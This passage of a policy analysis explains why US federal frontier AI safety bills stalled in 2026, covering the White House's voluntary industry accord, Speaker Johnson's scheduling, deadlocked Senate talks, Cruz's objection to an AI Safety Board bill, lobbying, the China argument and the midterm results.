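The White House's position changed on 20 January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order. Trump spent much of the next 18 months trying to limit state AI laws. On 14 September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had called for slower development, he wrote that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders into "oblivion and bankruptcy" and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus in Congress to his opposition.

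On 29 September, Trump had lunch with AI executives at the White House and promised never to "stifle" the technology. He also announced a voluntary accord and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) describes the four layers of control that the accord asks of each company:

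- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment
- internal teams that check whether the safeguards are working
- outside auditors
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports on problems and how the company fixed them.

The signatories included Trump, Elon Musk, and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. AP later named Sam Altman as OpenAI's signatory, but Common Dreams named the company's president, Greg Brockman, who was at the lunch. When asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said he thought it was "morally binding".

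The accord calls for outside audits, as the FRONTIER Act would require. But the Act would fine a company that skipped its audit, while a company that ignored the accord would risk only embarrassment. The accord also leaves open the possibility of a law, stating that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

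The accord may have eased the pressure on the House to legislate. Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' principles when reporters asked him about legislation. But the accord didn't cause the bipartisan Senate talks to stall, because the negotiators had described them as stuck before the lunch.

Trump supported some federal role in AI and was open to a federal law, but a very different one from those most of the bills' sponsors wanted. In its legislative framework of March 2026, his administration asked Congress to pass a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would override state laws. The executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary government testing of advanced models before their wider release.

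Nobody knows whether President Trump would have vetoed the FRONTIER Act, because no frontier bill reached him. The best evidence may be his administration's response to Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, whose requirements for safety plans and 15-day incident reports were milder versions of duties in the FRONTIER Act. Broadband Breakfast reported that the White House was "categorically opposed" to the Utah bill. The White House was probably objecting in part to states regulating AI at all, so it might have been more open to the same duties in a federal law.

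### The Speaker

Johnson's role is easier to document than the president's, because the Speaker largely decides what the House votes on. On 13 September he said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation. The House was due to be in recess from the end of that week until after the midterm elections. A group of Democrats asked him to delay the recess until the House had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. By 16 September, 107 Democrats had signed on, including Sam Liccardo of California. Saxena quotes Liccardo as saying, the day after he joined, that he hadn't yet seen "a serious AI bill come to the floor".

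After the White House lunch, Johnson promised that Congress would keep "steady hands at the wheel" and continue to deliberate, but he did not commit to writing any legislation. The FRONTIER Act, which had Republican and Democratic sponsors, would have been the obvious candidate for a September vote. It had not had a hearing, and a Speaker could reasonably hesitate to rush a bill that creates a new regulator. But Johnson did not set a date for a hearing, which makes that reason less convincing.

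### The Senate talks

The Senate talks are the most revealing failure because the two senators best placed to block the bill were helping to negotiate it. Thune controlled the floor and Cruz controlled the committee, but they and Klobuchar had not reached an agreement.

The talks stalled within weeks. On 10 September, Gold reported that senators might introduce a bill within days. The next morning, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go and noted that Maria Cantwell had publicly raised concerns about it. As the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, Cantwell was hard for the negotiators to ignore. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of action before the midterms was essentially gone. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan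 AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz told them that there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. He said this frustrated him.

The negotiators didn't publish a list of their disagreements, but press accounts from mid-September reported that they differed on who would run the safety tests and how much power the government would have to block a release. Cantwell wanted federal agencies to lead the testing. Cruz was wary of giving the Commerce Department too much authority, as his objection to another bill soon showed. It is reasonable to infer that this difference was a major obstacle to agreement, but none of the participants has confirmed it.

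### How one senator stopped the AI Safety Board

Later on 29 September, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, but Cruz objected. Under this procedure, the Senate can pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote, but a single objection stops the bill, so senators mostly use the procedure for uncontroversial business.

The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had to implement safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Brian Schatz co-sponsored the bill, and Andy Kim spoke in favor of it. It had no number yet, but it may be the same bill as the Artificial Intelligence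 Risk Management and Security Act, which all three senators sponsored that autumn.

Warner said that the bill was "as pared down as possible" and that every senator he had talked to, in either party, thought Congress needed to act. He was probably trying to make a Republican object in public five weeks before an election, since he can hardly have expected the bill to pass this way.

According to Roll Call, Cruz gave several reasons for objecting:

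- The bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He preferred a role for "independent judges".
- Federal standards must also deal with the growing number of state laws.
- The United States is in an economic and ideological race with China.
- Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner", and a strong bill needs both parties.

The complaint about authority reflects a real policy disagreement. Anthropic's draft bill, which the company took to lawmakers the following month, would also have a judge make the final decision. The complaint about process is partly fair, because the bill had only Democratic sponsors and no committee had examined it. But Cruz chaired the committee that could have examined it, and he was holding his own negotiations in private.

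The bill failed that day without an ordinary Senate vote, so this episode doesn't show that it would have lost one. Some Republicans wanted some kind of action. Josh Hawley argued in an op-ed that day for mandatory testing before release, and said he planned a bill on AI companies' liability. Thom Tillis of North Carolina suggested a much milder approach, in which the industry would work out rules it could accept and perhaps a form of certification. He saw the White House meeting as a way to start that process.

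### What industry did

The influence of lobbying is harder to establish than the decisions of Trump, Johnson and Cruz. Companies must disclose how much they spend on federal lobbying each quarter, but not how much they spend on each bill. The total can include work on chip exports, copyright, taxes and data centers. Election spending is just as hard to interpret, because donors often support candidates who already agree with them. No frontier AI bill reached a vote in either chamber, so there is no voting record to compare with the donations.

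The industry's public positions are easier to trace, and they conflict. NetChoice, a technology trade group, criticized the June draft of the Great American AI Act for its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner. It warned that the draft's audits and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA, the trade group that wants a single national standard, was not among the nine organizations Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act.

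Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had more direct influence. He and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, counseled the president as Trump argued for unrestricted development, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. Huang and Mark Zuckerberg also played down fears of runaway AI. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so it has a lot to lose from any law that slows them down. If industry pressure did stop legislation, advising Trump directly may have been the most effective route, because a company that persuades the president doesn't need to persuade Congress. But Trump had revoked Biden's order in his first hours in office, so he may have needed little persuading.

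Several frontier developers publicly took the opposite position. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for leading companies to slow down, while Altman and Musk called for time for safety measures to catch up. Altman had asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023. These statements rule out the simplest lobbying explanation, that a united industry blocked all regulation.

They don't show that the same companies would have accepted a strict bill. One policy lawyer considered Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and AP reported in December that it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. Schatz argued on the Senate floor that companies approaching the largest stock market listings in history couldn't be trusted to put safety ahead of shareholder profit. Anthropic was planning to go public as early as November. The prospect of a listing could lead a company to oppose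 a strict law, because the law would threaten its growth, or to support one, because a serious accident could destroy much of its value.

The industry also lost some important fights. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill at a committee hearing and then asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. An explanation based on industry power has to account for why the companies could stop federal rules but not the states. One answer is that blocking a bill in Congress takes much less power than passing one, and the industry needed Congress to pass the moratorium.

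Opposition also came from outside industry. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA gave the June draft a "hard no" because it would block state laws. Some supporters of tougher rules also spent money on advocacy. A group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier development, according to AP, but it began in the first days of December, too late to affect the 2026 bills.

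### Disagreement among supporters

Members of Congress who wanted a frontier AI law proposed at least five different regulators, and their plans ranged from private audits to a halt in advanced AI development. AP found them still divided in December.

State law caused the most difficult disagreement, because each possible answer lost supporters that a bill needed:

- **Overriding state laws** was part of the price for Cruz and the White House. But it drew opposition from unions, many state lawmakers and some conservatives. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter" in June. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the June draft's outside verifiers but wanted states to continue to lead.
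- **Letting stricter state laws stand** suited Trahan and Lieu. But it gave companies no guarantee of uniform rules, which was the main thing many of them wanted from Congress.

The FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties when it overrode some state laws. Trahan's rewrite dropped that override, and Obernolte had not signed on to it by 1 December. The rewrite also widened the reporting and audit duties, so state law may not have been his only concern.

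Liccardo said in September that both the large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and outside audits, and he thought Congress could move quickly on them. But even in a short bill limited to those subjects, lawmakers would have had to decide whether California, New York and Illinois could keep their own rules, because disclosure and reporting are central to the state frontier laws and Illinois also requires audits. This may be the best explanation for why these widely supported measures didn't pass by themselves.

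Disagreement is normal before a law passes, and committees exist partly to resolve it. But none of the frontier AI bills introduced in 2025 and 2026 is known to have reached a committee markup, so nobody learned how many members would have accepted a compromise.

### The argument about China

Opponents of strict rules most often pointed to China. On 28 September, Johnson told Fox Business that the United States did not need a moratorium and that heavy regulation would make it "lose the race to China", according to The New Indian Express. He said the next day's White House meeting aimed for "the right balance" between innovation and some form of oversight. Liccardo, who supports safety rules, also said the argument he hears against them is competition with China.

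The argument is strongest against measures that delay a release. If American developers are only months ahead, a 45-day review of every new model would use up a noticeable part of their lead, and an open-ended pause could erase it. The argument is much weaker against incident reports, published safety plans and yearly audits, which take money and staff time but don't keep a model off the market. Most of the FRONTIER Act's duties are of this kind, although its emergency orders could stop a model, but only when a catastrophe was imminent.

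The administration's chip policy also fits poorly with its argument about the race with China. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues, although none had shipped. Those chips would have helped Chinese developers far more directly than an American reporting rule. Johnson was more consistent, since he supported new limits on chip sales to China.

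Liccardo instead sees competition with China as a reason to cooperate on safety. He plans a bill that would let American AI companies, universities and think tanks work with Chinese counterparts on shared safety metrics and testing methods. If both countries took similar precautions, neither would fall far behind because of them.

Johnson and Cruz both publicly cited China as a reason, so its place in the debate is well documented. It is much less certain that the argument changed anyone's mind, because a member who already opposed regulation could use it without basing their position on it.

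### The calendar and the lame-duck session

The Hugging Face attack became public in July, and the House left in mid-September for the rest of the campaign, so Congress had very little time to respond to the summer's incidents. Schatz wanted the Senate to return before the election if AI caused a catastrophe, and otherwise to take up the issue in the lame-duck session.

When members of Congress returned in November, they had other urgent work. They still had to settle military spending for fiscal year 2027 and agree on the yearly defense policy bill, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Senator Tim Kaine expected the two to "get resolved at the same time", as Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports, so a dispute over spending could hold up both.

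Congress passes a defense policy bill nearly every year, and members often attach unrelated measures to it. In 2026 they tried to attach limits on chip exports. The push gained support after Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both backed adding chip restrictions. The four bills that Lau and colleagues name as sources for the language are all part of this push, so passing them would not create safety duties for frontier developers. Lawmakers were still circulating versions of the text in November.

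The calendar explains why Congress didn't finish a bill in the autumn of 2026, but not why it hadn't started earlier, since S. 2938 had been pending for almost a year by then. The September recess was also a choice, as the Democrats who asked Johnson to cancel it pointed out.

### What the election changed

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. They take control of the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

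The election result gave Democrats a reason to wait, since they could expect to write a stronger bill in January than they could negotiate in December. Trahan published her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act 16 days after the election. Schumer's spokeswoman said he was preparing to "hit the ground running in January", and Cruz said he hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress. None of them said the election had made them give up on 2026, so its effect on the lame-duck session is an inference. Lieu still wanted his bill to pass before the session ended.

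The election result doesn't clearly show what voters think about frontier AI safety. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. But the question combined two different issues, and many of the 56% may have been thinking about electricity prices. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. An AP-NORC poll in September asked more directly about the technology and found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but it doesn't show which law they would support.

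Several people who controlled the schedule in 2026 will lose that power. *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026) reports that Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to replace Guthrie at Energy and Commerce. Cantwell would normally replace Cruz at Senate Commerce, and Johnson will lose control of the House floor.

Trump will keep his veto power. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if all Democrats vote to override, they will need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.
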